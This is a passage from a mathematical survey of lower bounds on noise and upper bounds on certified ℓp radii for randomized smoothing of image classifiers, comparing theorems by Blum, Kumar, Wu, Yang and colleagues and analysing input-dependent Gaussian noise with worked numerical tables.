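E η² ≥ (ε²/200) · (1 − δ)/δ².

Blum and colleagues combine two arguments, one for large δ and one for small δ.

For large δ, Chebyshev's inequality is enough. It shows that η lies in the interval from −ε/2 to ε/2 with probability at least 1 − 4Eη²/ε². This interval does not overlap with its copy moved by ε, so η + ε lies in the original interval with probability at most 4Eη²/ε². The two probabilities can differ by at most δ, so Eη² ≥ ε²(1 − δ)/8.

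This bound is weak when δ is small. A better argument shows that no interval of length ε can hold more than δ of the probability. We divide the line into tiles of length ε. As we move from any tile to any other, the probability rises at some steps and falls at others. If we take the tiles just before each rise and shift them by ε, we get the tiles just after each rise. The total rise is therefore the difference between the probabilities of one event under D and under a shifted copy of D, which is at most δ. So no two tiles differ by more than δ, and since tiles far from the origin have almost no probability, no tile can hold more than δ.

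About 2τ/ε + 1 tiles cover the interval from −τ to τ, so |η| exceeds τ with probability at least 1 − (2τ/ε + 1)δ. Choosing τ = ε(1 − δ)/(4δ) in Markov's inequality gives

E|η| ≥ ε(1 − δ)²/(8δ).

Squaring this and taking the larger of the two bounds gives the constant 1/200. Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimise constants.

### From one direction to all pixels

In d dimensions, moving the noise by any perturbation v in the attacker's ball shifts the noise's component along v by ‖v‖₂. Ignoring the other components can't increase the total variation distance, so the one-dimensional bound applies with ‖v‖₂ in place of ε.

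For p above 2, the longest perturbations in the ball change every pixel by the same absolute amount and have Euclidean length ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). The theorem depends on there being many such directions. If an ℓ∞ attacker could only brighten the whole image evenly, adding the same random brightness shift to every pixel, with a standard deviation of a few times ε, would protect the classifier in any dimension. But the attacker can also brighten the left half and darken the right, or use a checkerboard pattern, and noise in overall brightness doesn't protect against those changes.

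So the proof needs many orthogonal perturbations of this length. Blum and colleagues build them by doubling. They start with the one-entry vector (1) and repeatedly replace each vector u with (u, u) and (u, −u). Each step keeps the vectors orthogonal and doubles both their number and their number of entries, which gives b orthogonal vectors with b entries each whenever b is a power of two. For any other d, they take b to be the largest power of two below d, which is more than d/2, and fill the remaining pixels with zeros.

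After scaling to ℓp norm ε, each vector has Euclidean length ε·b^(1/2 − 1/p). By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its squared components along these b directions. Adding up the one-dimensional bounds gives their main theorem, for p ≥ 2:

E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε² d^(2 − 2/p)/800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

The mean square of the noise per pixel is at least of order ε²·d^(1 − 2/p). This lower bound is constant in d for p = 2 and grows linearly with d for p = ∞. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p) provides the guarantee, so the bound's dependence on d cannot be improved.

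### The bound in numbers

To show the effect of the constants, the table gives the root-mean-square noise per pixel for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and two classes.

| | δ = 0.5 (p1 = 0.75) | δ = 0.98 (p1 = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| lower bound from the theorem | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| lower bound with sharper constants | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise that meets the total variation condition | 9.0 | 2.6 |
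| Gaussian noise that certifies the radius | 18 | 5.2 |

At δ = 0.98, the theorem requires noise of only 16 intensity levels, a quarter of the smallest noise level in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. At this δ, the bound would reach half the pixel range only for colour images of about 1,800 × 1,800 pixels.

Much of the gap comes from rounding in the proof. A Hadamard matrix (a complete set of d orthogonal ±1 vectors) exists for both image sizes used here, so the step from d down to d/2 is unnecessary. The Chebyshev bound is also well above the combined formula with its 1/200 at both values of δ. Keeping d and using the Chebyshev bound directly gives the second row. A further factor of two separates the total variation condition from the Gaussian certificate. Even the sharper bound at δ = 0.98 is 0.61, a noise level at which smoothed ImageNet classifiers still work reasonably well.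 The theorem therefore establishes how the required noise grows with d, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is unachievable for an image of ordinary size.

### Noise in most pixels, and the question of heavy tails

A bound on the total noise would still allow nearly all of it to sit in a few pixels that the classifier could ignore. Blum and colleagues exclude this by peeling off pixels one at a time. They remove the noisiest pixel and apply the theorem to the other d − 1. The premise still holds, because a perturbation of the remaining pixels is also a perturbation of the whole image. The noisiest remaining pixel must have at least the average noise, which gives a bound for the second-noisiest pixel of the original image. Repeating the step gives, for the pixel in i-th place,

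E ηᵢ² ≥ (ε² (d − i + 1)^(1 − 2/p)/800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

At least 99% of the pixels therefore have noise variance of order ε²·d^(1 − 2/p)·(1 − δ)/δ², though with a smaller constant than in the overall bound. For ℓ∞, the root-mean-square bound that holds for 99% of the pixels is a tenth of the overall one, or 0.06 at δ = 0.5 on the large image.

They add a result for independent, identically distributed noise. For p > 2, the noise ζ in a single pixel must satisfy

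P(|ζ| > s) ≥ (cε(1 − δ)/(sδ))^(2p/(p − 2))

for some s above cε(1 − δ)/δ, where c is an absolute constant. The argument runs through the largest of the d noise values. The theorem forces its expected size to grow like d^(1/2 − 1/p), and a distribution whose tail stayed below this power law everywhere would not produce such large values. For ℓ∞ the exponent is 2. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a Gaussian or exponential distribution.

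That conclusion is too strong, because the inequality has to hold only at one value of s. Gaussian noise with σ = 5.2 certifies 8/255 on the large image at p1 = 0.99 and satisfies the inequality at s = σ, yet it still has light tails. The word "heavy-tailed" would fit if one fixed distribution had to work in every dimension, but no distribution can. Shifting independent noise by ε in each of d pixels gives d independent observations of the shift, so the total variation distance tends to 1 as d grows for any fixed distribution, heavy-tailed or not. For example, the limit also falls like 1/√d for Cauchy noise.

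### Large variance without a certificate

The theorem bounds the size of the noise but not accuracy, so Yang and colleagues call it indirect evidence. In their view, large noise in each component suggests that the problem is hard but does not directly limit how useful smoothing can be for robust classification.

Noise can have a large variance and still barely reduce accuracy, as a mixture of two Gaussians shows. Each noisy copy of an image gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation per pixel of 0.01 with probability 1 − a, or 1,000 with probability a. For a = 0.1, the root-mean-square noise per pixel is 316, about sixty times what Gaussian smoothing requires to certify a radius of 8/255 at p1 = 0.99. Yet nine noisy copies out of ten look just like the original image. If the base classifier recognises those, the smoothed classifier returns the right label.

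But the mixture gives no useful certificate. A perturbation much longer than the tiny noise but much shorter than the huge noise moves the nearly clean copies, a share 1 − a, to a region where the original image had almost no copies. The worst-case base classifier can then mislabel all the moved copies.

Whatever robustness remains has to come from the huge noise. Suppose that this noise wipes out the image, so that the base classifier gives each label l a fixed share q(l) of these copies, whatever the input. Take an image whose nearly clean copies all receive label l. After the perturbation, l may be left with a probability of only a·q(l), while another label m may have 1 − a + a·q(m). The certificate therefore requires

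a·q(l) > 1 − a + a·q(m)

for every other label m. But the right-hand side is also the probability of m at an image whose nearly clean copies all receive label m. If the inequality holds, l wins there too, and the smoothed classifier returns l for every image. Beyond the reach of the tiny noise, the mixture can certify only a constant classifier. In the example with a = 0.1, and two labels that share the huge-noise copies equally, p1 is 0.95 and the certified Euclidean radius is about 0.017. On the large image, this amounts to an ℓ∞ radius of about a hundredth of one intensity level.

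A milder mixture explains part of the gap in the table. It leaves 91% of the copies practically clean and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.1 to the other 9%. For every perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel, the total variation distance is at most about 0.98. The root-mean-square noise is 1.5, compared with 2.6 for a Gaussian that meets the same condition. But because a perturbation can move 91% of the copies at once, this noise does not certify 8/255 at p1 = 0.99. The theorem requires so little noise when the threshold δ is close to 1 because rare large values are then enough to meet the total variation condition.

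The objection is therefore right about the logic, but the mixture does not avoid the limit. A theorem about the trade-off itself must include some accuracy requirement, as the cotype theorem of Yang and colleagues does. Whether a task's classes remain distinguishable under large noise is a separate question, and in some tasks they do.

### An earlier bound under a stricter requirement

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, had already proved a lower bound on noise, but for a different notion of robustness. They measure how much the distributions of two noisy inputs differ using Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number α > 1. A larger α gives more weight to events that are much more likely under one distribution than under the other. They require the divergence to be at most κα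 for every α, where κ is a fixed constant.

For an ℓ∞ radius r, they show that the expected size of the largest noise coordinate must be at least of order r√d/√κ if κ is at most a constant. Gaussian noise meets this requirement with an expected largest coordinate of order r√(d log d)/√κ. The extra factor √(log d) is about 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. It arises because they measure noise by its largest coordinate, and the largest of d Gaussian values is roughly √(2 log d) times σ. They use techniques from differential privacy, where similar bounds limit how accurately one can publish averages of private data.

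Noise can give a certificate without meeting this requirement. Noise uniform on a cube certifies a small radius but fails the requirement for every κ, because its Rényi divergence from a shifted copy is infinite, as is its Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zheng and colleagues' bound therefore does not constrain such noise, and Yang and colleagues object that this notion of robustness implies nothing about the original problem. The objection is a fair account of what Zheng and colleagues proved, but their rate of √d for ℓ∞ is correct, since Blum and colleagues obtain it from the ordinary guarantee.

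### The best shape for a given amount of noise

If the amount of noise has to grow with d, its shape can still affect the constant, and a bad shape can make the dependence on d worse. Yang and colleagues study this geometrically. Let the noise be uniform on a set of volume 1, and let the attacker move the set a short distance in the direction v. The volume of the moved set that lies outside the original is the probability that a worst-case classifier can assign to the wrong label without changing p1. For a convex set, this volume grows at a rate equal to the length of v times the area of the set's shadow along v. For inputs with p1 just above 1/2, the best noise has the smallest maximum growth rate over all v in the attacker's ball.

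The solution is a Wulff crystal, a shape from the physics of crystal growth that minimises surface energy for a given volume. Up to scale, it is the set of all points obtained by multiplying each corner of the attacker's ball by a number between 0 and 1 and adding the results. It is a ball for an ℓ2 attacker and a cube for an ℓ1 attacker. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and it has no simple description in high dimensions.

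The proof first replaces the largest growth rate over the corners with the average. This average is a surface energy that weights each piece of surface by the mean of |n·v| over all corners v, where n is the direction the surface faces. By a classical theorem, the Wulff crystal is the shape with the least energy. Because of the crystal's symmetry, its growth rate is the same for every corner of the attacker's ball. Its largest growth rate therefore equals its average, and no other shape can have a smaller largest rate.

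For ℓ∞, the corners v are the vectors with entries ±1. If n has many entries of similar size, n·v is a sum of many small random terms, and the mean of |n·v| is close to 0.8 for any such n. The surface energy is then nearly proportional to ordinary surface area. The ball has the least surface area for its volume, so it is nearly optimal in high dimensions, although the exact optimum, the crystal, is a complicated polytope. For the direction (1, …, 1), Yang and colleagues find a growth rate of about 1.65√d for the ball. They find the same limit for the crystal, using a partly heuristic calculation that they checked numerically. The rate is 2.17√d for the ℓ1 ball and d for the cube, because moving the cube diagonally pushes d of its faces outward at once.

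The theorem extends from uniform noise to densities whose level sets, the surfaces of equal density, have the shape of the crystal. It still concerns only inputs with p1 close to 1/2, and it compares distributions whose level sets enclose equal volumes, which controls the variance only indirectly. Yang and colleagues also give radii for particular distributions at any p1. Putting σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.99 into their formulas gives the following ℓ∞ radii, in intensity levels:

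| Noise | Level sets | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | spheres | 5.35 | 0.76 |
| density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) | spheres | 5.35 | 0.76 |
| uniform on a Euclidean ball | sphere | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Laplace | cross-polytopes | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) | cubes | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| uniform on a cube | cube | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Noise with cubical level sets loses a further factor of √d, and no value of p1 away from the extremes makes up for this loss. The uniform ball has the ideal shape but does worse than the Gaussian because its sharp edge caps the radius even when p1 is 1. This disadvantage disappears as p1 approaches 1/2, where the theorem applies.

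The Laplace radius is smaller than the Gaussian one by a factor of √2, although the pixel-summing classifier gives nearly the same upper bound for both. The pixel-counting classifier used earlier against Cauchy noise gives a tighter bound for Laplace noise. For independent noise with a smooth density, the certified ℓ∞ radius in high dimension approaches Φ⁻¹(p1)/√(d·I), where I is the Fisher information of the noise in one pixel, which measures how easily a small shift can be detected. For a given σ, the Fisher information is at least 1/σ², with equality only for the Gaussian. The Gaussian therefore gives the largest certified radius among such noise at equal σ and p1, in the limit of large d.

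Yang and colleagues found that the shape of the noise can still affect how well networks recognise images. At equal σ, convolutional networks learned CIFAR-10 much better under uniform cube noise than under Gaussian or Laplace noise. A fully connected network showed no such difference, and the advantage vanished when they rotated the noise by a fixed random-looking matrix. The advantage therefore depends on how convolutions, images and this noise interact. Much of their improvement in certified accuracy against ℓ1 attackers came from this better training.

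Against ℓ∞ attackers on CIFAR-10, noise with spherical level sets gave higher certified accuracy than cubical or cross-polytope noise. The comparison used networks trained at a range of noise levels between 0.15 and 1.5, with still higher levels for cubical noise, and took the best certified accuracy for each shape at every radius. Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap between Gaussian noise and cubical noise with density exp(−‖z‖∞/λ). With Gaussian noise, certified accuracy was between 40% and 60% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28/255 on ImageNet. With cubical noise, the radii for roughly the same accuracy were 0.04/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002/255 on ImageNet.

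## The limit when the noise may change with the input

The theorems so far use one noise distribution for every image. A defender could instead add less noise where the classes are hard to tell apart and more where they are easy to tell apart. Yang and colleagues prove that, under an accuracy condition, letting the noise vary with the input does not improve the order d^(1/p − 1/2). Their theorem covers any smoothing scheme, meaning any family of distributions q_x, one for each input x. The smoothed classifier draws its noisy copies of x from q_x. This distribution need not be centred at x or resemble the distribution at a neighbouring input. In ordinary smoothing, q_x is the same distribution for every input, shifted by x.

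### Useful smoothing schemes

The theorem assumes two classes. A base classifier is then just a set U, the region where it returns the first label, and q_x(U) is the probability of that label at x. Yang and colleagues call a scheme (ε, s, ℓ)-useful for a norm if it meets two conditions:

- Robustness: if x and y are less than ε apart, every U with q_x(U) ≥ 1/2 + s also has q_y(U) ≥ 1/2.
- Accuracy: if x and y are at distance 1 or more, some U has |q_x(U) − q_y(U)| ≥ ℓ.

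The first condition is a label-probability certificate of radius ε for inputs with p1 = 1/2 + s. The second rules out noise so wide that it makes all images look alike. This second condition looks weak because U may differ from pair to pair and no single classifier has to perform well on any task. If a pair violates it for a tiny ℓ, no statistical test can reliably tell a noisy copy of x from a noisy copy of y.

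For Gaussian noise and p ≥ 2, images at distance 1 are hardest to tell apart when they differ in a single pixel. Such pairs give ℓ = 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 0.68 at σ = 0.5 and 0.08 at σ = 5.2.

The theorem states that there are constants c and K such that every useful scheme with s/ℓ < c satisfies, for p ≥ 2,

ε ≤ K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4) · d^(1/p − 1/2).

For p below 2 the factor with d disappears, so the theorem only says that the radius cannot grow with the dimension.

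### From noisy copies to points in a Hilbert space

The proof treats the scheme as a map from each image x to a distribution q_x, and measures distances between distributions by total variation. The accuracy condition requires images at distance 1 or more to map to distributions at least ℓ apart. The robustness condition implies, by a short argument, that images less than ε apart map to distributions at most 2s apart.

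Let G(a) be the largest probability that q_y gives to any region with probability a under q_x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best region is built by adding points in order of decreasing density ratio q_y/q_x. Each further unit of q_x-probability therefore adds less q_y-probability than the one before, so G is concave. The total variation distance is the largest value of G(a) − a. This difference is also concave and never negative, so its value at a = 1/2 is at least half its largest value. The robustness condition, with x and y exchanged, limits the value at 1/2 to at most s, so the total variation distance is at most 2s. With two classes the score gap δ equals 2s, so this is the same condition that Blum and colleagues derive for fixed noise.

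The next step replaces distributions with points in a Hilbert space, a space with Euclidean lengths and angles but possibly infinitely many dimensions. Each x is represented by the function that equals 1 in the region under the graph of the density of q_x and 0 elsewhere. The squared distance between two such functions is the volume between the two graphs, which is twice the total variation distance. Dividing the functions by √2 makes the distance between the points for x and y equal to the square root of the total variation distance. Images less than ε apart then map to points within √(2s) of each other, and images at distance 1 or more map to points at least √ℓ apart.

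### From two distances to a linear map

A map that controls only two distances in this way is called a threshold map. The term comes from Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn (2014), in *Sketching and Embedding are Equivalent for Norms*. They studied which norms allow vectors to be replaced by short random summaries, called sketches, from which one can still tell whether two vectors are close or far apart. Earlier work had shown that, for ℓp norms with p above 2, constant-size sketches cannot distinguish close vectors from distant ones to within a constant factor. A smoothing scheme resembles a sketch because its noisy copies must look similar for close images and different for distant ones.

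Andoni and colleagues turn a threshold map into a linear map. A chain of short steps connects any two distant inputs, and each step moves the image point by at most √(2s), so the map cannot stretch large distances much. They then replace the distances between image points by their square roots, which is possible within a Hilbert space, and keep only a coarse net of inputs. An extension theorem extends the map to the remaining inputs without stretching distances too much. Averaging over all translations makes the distance between the images of x and y depend only on x − y. Finally, theorems of Aharoni, Maurey, Mityagin and Nikishin from functional analysis produce a linear map T.

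T maps into a space where a vector v has size (Σ|vᵢ|^0.99)^(1/0.99). This is not a norm, because the triangle inequality fails for exponents below 1, but the rest of the proof does not need that inequality. An exponent of 1 would be more natural, but whether such a map always exists with bounded distortion is equivalent to a problem Kwapień posed in 1969, which Andoni and colleagues describe as open.

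The distortion of T is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. Yang and colleagues obtain a distortion of at most a constant times (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε. A large certified radius would therefore give a linear copy of the ℓp norm with little distortion. (If one rescales distances before the last step, the same argument gives the exponent 1/2 in place of 1/4.)

### The cotype-2 constant

The last part of the proof shows that every such copy is badly distorted. Take some vectors x₁, …, xₙ, give each an independent random sign σⱼ = ±1, and add them up. In Euclidean space the mean squared length of the sum is Σ‖xⱼ‖², because the cross terms cancel on average. Other norms can allow much shorter sums. The cotype-2 constant C₂ of a norm is the smallest C for which

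E‖Σ σⱼxⱼ‖ ≥ (1/C) · (Σ ‖xⱼ‖²)^(1/2)

holds for all finite sequences of vectors.

For a lower bound on C₂, take the d coordinate vectors, each with a 1 in one pixel and 0 elsewhere. They all have ℓp norm 1, so the sum of squares on the right is d. Whatever the signs, their signed sum has entries ±1 and therefore ℓp norm d^(1/p). This gives

C₂ ≥ √d / d^(1/p) = d^(1/2 − 1/p),

which is √d for ℓ∞. No norm on d coordinates has a constant of larger order than √d, so ℓ∞ is a worst case among all norms, up to a constant factor.

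For ℓ∞, suppose T shrinks no vector, so each of the d coordinate vectors has size at least 1 after the map. Random signs behave almost the same in the target space as in Euclidean space, so adding the d images with random signs gives a vector of average size at least 0.70√d. Before the map, the same signed sum has ℓ∞ norm 1. T therefore stretches some vector by a factor of at least 0.70√d, so its distortion is at least that large. Comparing this with the upper bound (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε gives the theorem.

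The signed sums are attacks that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and the coordinate vectors are attacks that change one pixel. The theorem therefore means, roughly, that noise cannot hide all small changes spread over the image without also hiding large changes to single pixels.

With Gaussian noise, the certified radius scales with the same power of d. For s close to zero, it is about (s/ℓ)·d^(1/p − 1/2) when σ is large and somewhat smaller otherwise. Yang and colleagues do not compute K, so their bound, unlike those for fixed noise, cannot be converted into a number of intensity levels for an image of a given size.

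### Which confidence levels the theorem covers

Andoni and colleagues' step works only if the image points of distant inputs are more than eight times as far apart as those of close inputs. Yang and colleagues use a factor of nine, so √ℓ must be at least 9√(2s), which means s/ℓ ≤ 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the theorem applies only to inputs with p1 up to 0.506. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the limit on p1 is 0.504.

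At that level, the Gaussian certificate covers an ℓ∞ change of about a fortieth of one intensity level on a CIFAR-10 image. With the standard 100,000 samples, the procedure would abstain on about two thirds of such inputs, because it could not establish that p1 exceeds one half. A bound at low confidence also does not extend to high confidence, where the certified radius is larger.

The abstract's claim about nontrivial certified accuracy has no such restriction. The main text correctly says that the limit holds even when the confidence stays above one half by a constant, but that constant can be at most 1/162. The inputs that contribute to certified accuracy at large radii instead have p1 close to 1.

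The restriction comes mostly from the method of proof, and a more direct argument covers more cases. For a shift v, let F(v) be the total variation distance between q_x and q_(x+v), averaged over all x. F(v) is at most 2s if v is shorter than ε and at least ℓ if v has length 1 or more. Because total variation is a squared distance in a Hilbert space, F is a mixture of waves of the form 1 − cos(ω·v) with nonnegative weights. For one such wave, let M be the share of pixels that noticeably affect it.

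- If a randomly chosen pixel changes by a large random amount, the wave's average value is about M.
- If every pixel changes by an independent random amount of up to A/√d, the phases add up like the steps of a random walk. The average value is then at least M times a factor that approaches 1 as A grows.

Adding up the waves shows that small changes to all pixels must move the distributions almost as far as large changes to single pixels. Hence ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p) can be arbitrarily large only if 2s is at least ℓ. For every fixed s/ℓ below 1/2, the certified radius ε is therefore at most C·d^(1/p − 1/2), where the constant C depends on s/ℓ.

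The scheme can allow certified opposite labels for every pair at distance 1 only if s/ℓ is at most 1/2. If a base classifier gives x one label and y the other, each with probability 1/2 + s, its probability of either label differs by 2s between the two inputs, so ℓ must be at least 2s. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the condition s/ℓ < 1/2 holds for p1 up to 0.84.

No such theorem can hold once s reaches ℓ. Suppose a scheme returns the image unchanged with probability ℓ and otherwise returns a random image independent of the input. Any label probability then differs by at most ℓ between two inputs, so the scheme meets the robustness condition with s = ℓ for every ε. It also meets the accuracy condition, because the unchanged copies reveal the image. For ℓ = 0.4 it certifies every input with p1 ≥ 0.9 at any distance, but only because all of these inputs have the same label. The accuracy condition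 requires label probabilities to differ between inputs, but the labels can still be the same.

For larger p1, measuring accuracy at a distance R greater than 1 still gives a limit, with the bound on ε multiplied by R. At σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.99, R must exceed 2.33, which is twice the certified Euclidean radius. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by that much, so the argument then relies on inputs that are not images.

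### Conditions on all inputs and all pairs

Both conditions apply to the whole space, not just to natural images. A scheme can avoid the limit if it meets them only on black-and-white images. One such scheme rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and adds no noise. Any perturbation of less than 0.5 per pixel leaves the result for a black-and-white image unchanged, so every base classifier has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 on these images in any dimension. Two different black-and-white images also remain perfectly distinguishable. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the scheme isn't robust at grey images, where pixel values on either side of 0.5 are rounded to opposite values, however close they are.

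This does not help with photographs, which nearly always contain some pixels close to 0.5. But it shows that the theorem limits a guarantee with the same radius at every input. The radius of a practical certificate can vary between inputs and only needs to be large on the data.

The accuracy condition is also stricter than most tasks need. The lower bound on C₂ comes from pairs of images that differ in one colour value of one pixel. Noise that hides such a difference can still leave a task's classes easy to tell apart.

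The restriction to two classes is milder. Yang and colleagues leave open whether schemes designed for many classes could do better. They say the limit also applies to existing certificates, because these consider the two most likely labels and bound separately how much each probability can change. They also name certificates that use more information about the base classifier as a way to avoid the limit.

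### Gaussian noise of variable width

The theorem allows q_x to vary with x in any way, but a valid certificate has to account for this variation. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) work out how much this weakens the certificate for Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ(x) depends on the input. Varying σ is attractive because a small σ preserves detail near a decision boundary, while a large σ raises the cap on the certified radius for inputs far from it. They improved both accuracy and certified radii this way on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

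In high dimension, σ can be inferred from the length of the noise vector. On a CIFAR-10 image, this length is 27.7 ± 0.35 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 ± 0.32 at σ = 0.45. Suppose the base classifier returns the runner-up class whenever the noisy copy lies within 26.3 of x. It almost never does so at x, where σ = 0.5, but nearly always does at a practically identical image where σ = 0.45, so an attacker can change the smoothed label with a tiny perturbation.

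The general worst case has the same form. When the two Gaussians have different widths, the logarithm of their density ratio is quadratic, so the worst-case region for the runner-up is a ball or the outside of a ball rather than a half-space.

Súkeník and colleagues derive how far σ may drop between x and another input before no certificate at x can cover that input, even at distance zero. The smallest permitted ratios of the two values are:

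| | p1 = 0.9 | p1 = 0.99 | p1 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (28 × 28, grey) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (256 × 256, colour) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The exact limit is slightly stricter. The normal approximation gives a permitted relative change of about Φ⁻¹(p1)/√(2d), or a ratio of 0.970 for CIFAR-10 at p1 = 0.99.

Several earlier methods ignored this constraint. Alfarra and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues chose the best σ separately for each test image and then applied the formula for constant σ. That formula assumes that the classifier uses the same σ at every point of the certified ball. But the method may choose a different σ if an attacker changes the image, so the certificate applies to a constant-σ classifier rather than the one actually used. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that these results are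 not trustworthy. They report that Alfarra and colleagues later acknowledged the problem and tried to fix it with a method close to that of Wang and colleagues, who keep σ constant within each of several regions.

Their own certificate limits how fast σ may vary. They require

|log σ(x) − log σ(y)| ≤ r‖x − y‖₂

for all x and y. At distance R from x, the other value of σ then lies between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR). They prove that one only has to check these two extremes, and the certified radius is the largest R that passes both checks. In high dimension the result is close to

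σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p1) / √(1 + 2d·r²·σ(x)²).

The second term under the root reduces the radius when σ varies with the input. For r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the radius loses 0.4% at σ = 0.12, 2% at σ = 0.25 and 7% at σ = 0.5. On a 256 × 256 colour image it would lose 70% at σ = 0.5. The loss is small only if r is well below 1/(σ√(2d)), so even on CIFAR-10 σ may change by only a few per cent over a Euclidean distance of 1.

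Distances between typical images grow like √d, which gives σ more room to change from one image to another. If the average σ stays fixed as d grows, this offsets the tightening of the limit with dimension, and σ can still differ by a constant factor between typical images. Súkeník and colleagues argue that the average σ should also grow like √d, in which case the permitted relative difference in σ between two random test images falls like 1/√d.

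In the experiments, σ(x) increased with the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated images lie far from a decision boundary. The experiments used r = 0.01 and 0.02. The average σ(x) on CIFAR-10 was only about 5% above the base value, so the noise was nearly constant.

The gains were modest. Input-dependent noise gave higher certified accuracy than constant noise at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lower accuracy at 0.5, as the growing loss in the formula would suggest. The clearest benefit was a less abrupt drop in certified accuracy at the largest certifiable radius. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01 was 85.2%, 78.0% and 67.3% at the three noise levels, compared with 85.1%, 79.2% and 67.4% for constant noise. None of these differences was statistically significant. Differences in accuracy between classes did not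 shrink. For ImageNet, the certificate could not be computed because of numerical instability.

These are Euclidean certificates, so converting them to ℓp guarantees for p above 2 still multiplies the radius by d^(1/p − 1/2). Varying the width of Gaussian noise can raise the constant for some inputs, but the permitted variation is too small to offset the effect of dimension.

### The theorems side by side

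Yang and colleagues call their result more general than that of Kumar and colleagues because it covers every smoothing scheme. It is more general in the noise it allows, but less general in the confidence levels it covers. At p1 = 0.99, the theorems for fixed noise all apply and the published theorem of Yang and colleagues does not. However, theirs is the only one of the four that includes an accuracy requirement. For p above 2, the four theorems compare as follows.

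| Theorem | Noise allowed | Accuracy requirement | Confidence covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | independent across pixels, same symmetric distribution in each | none | p1 ≥ 1/2; bound weakens as p1 approaches 1 | certified radius at most of order σ·d^(1/p − 1/2) |
| Blum and colleagues | any distribution, same for all inputs | none in the theorem; loss of accuracy argued from the pixel range | any score gap below 1; bound weakens as the gap approaches 1 | noise variance at least of order ε²·d^(1 − 2/p) in 99% of pixels |
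| Wu and colleagues | spherically symmetric, same for all inputs | none | p1 up to 1 − 5·10⁻⁷ | certified radius at most 5R/d^(1 − 1/p), with R the typical length of the noise vector |
| Yang and colleagues | any distribution, may differ between inputs | label probabilities can differ by ℓ for every pair at distance 1 or more | p1 up to 1/2 + ℓ/162 | certified radius at most of order (s/ℓ)^(1/4)·d^(1/p − 1/2) |

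## Whether large noise must destroy accuracy

Given the limits for p above 2, a defender's only option is to let the noise grow with the dimension. This helps only if the base classifier can still classify very noisy images correctly, and none of the theorems settles whether it can. Blum and colleagues predict that the required noise will eventually make smoothed classifiers trivial, while Yang and colleagues replace the question with their condition on all distant pairs of inputs. In some tasks, however, the noise can grow without limit while the accuracy and the certified ℓ∞ radius stay the same.

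### Two grey images

In this illustrative task, which is not a model of real photographs, every image is uniformly grey. All pixels are 0.5 − m in the dark class and 0.5 + m in the bright class. The base classifier averages the d pixel values of a noisy copy and returns "bright" if the average is above 0.5.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel gives the average a standard deviation of only σ/√d. If σ = c√d for some constant c, the average has the same standard deviation c in every dimension, and the base classifier is right with probability

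p1 = Φ(m/c).

The certified Euclidean radius is σΦ⁻¹(p1) = c√d · m/c = m√d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of exactly m for every d. No classifier could achieve a larger radius on both classes, because an attacker who changes every pixel by m can turn either image into the same mid-grey image.

For m = 0.1 and p1 = 0.99, σ is about 2.4 on a CIFAR-sized image and 16.7 on a 224 × 224 image. On the larger image, the noise in each pixel value is 83 times the difference between the classes, but averaging over all 150,528 values reduces it to 0.043. The larger noise also avoids the sampling cap, which limited the similar example at σ = 0.5 to a radius of 1.25/255. Here, the standard 100,000 samples certify a radius of about 0.098, or 25/255, at either image size.

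The base classifier can still recognize a bright image even if it first clips every noisy pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. At σ = 16.7, clipping turns about 98% of the pixels pure black or pure white, but a bright image still produces slightly more white pixels than black ones. This difference is enough for p1 = 0.97 and a certified ℓ∞ radius of about 0.08.

The example is consistent with all four theorems:

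| Theorem | What it requires at p1 = 0.99 | Grey images with m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | ℓ∞ radius at most 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ∞ radius at most about 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Blum and colleagues | noise per pixel at least 0.028 (d = 3,072) or 0.20 (d = 150,528) | 2.4 or 16.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | nothing, because the accuracy condition fails | 0.1 |

For images that differ by 1 in a single pixel, the accuracy condition holds only up to ℓ = 0.17 at σ = 2.4 and ℓ = 0.024 at σ = 16.7, so it fails for any fixed ℓ once d is large enough. This failure doesn't reduce accuracy on the task, because images from different classes always differ in more than one pixel.

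### A label that depends on ten pixels

Now suppose the classes differ in only ten pixels, which are all 0 in one class and all 1 in the other, the largest contrast the pixel range allows. Every other pixel is 0.5 in both classes. The best base classifier averages the ten pixels and ignores the rest.

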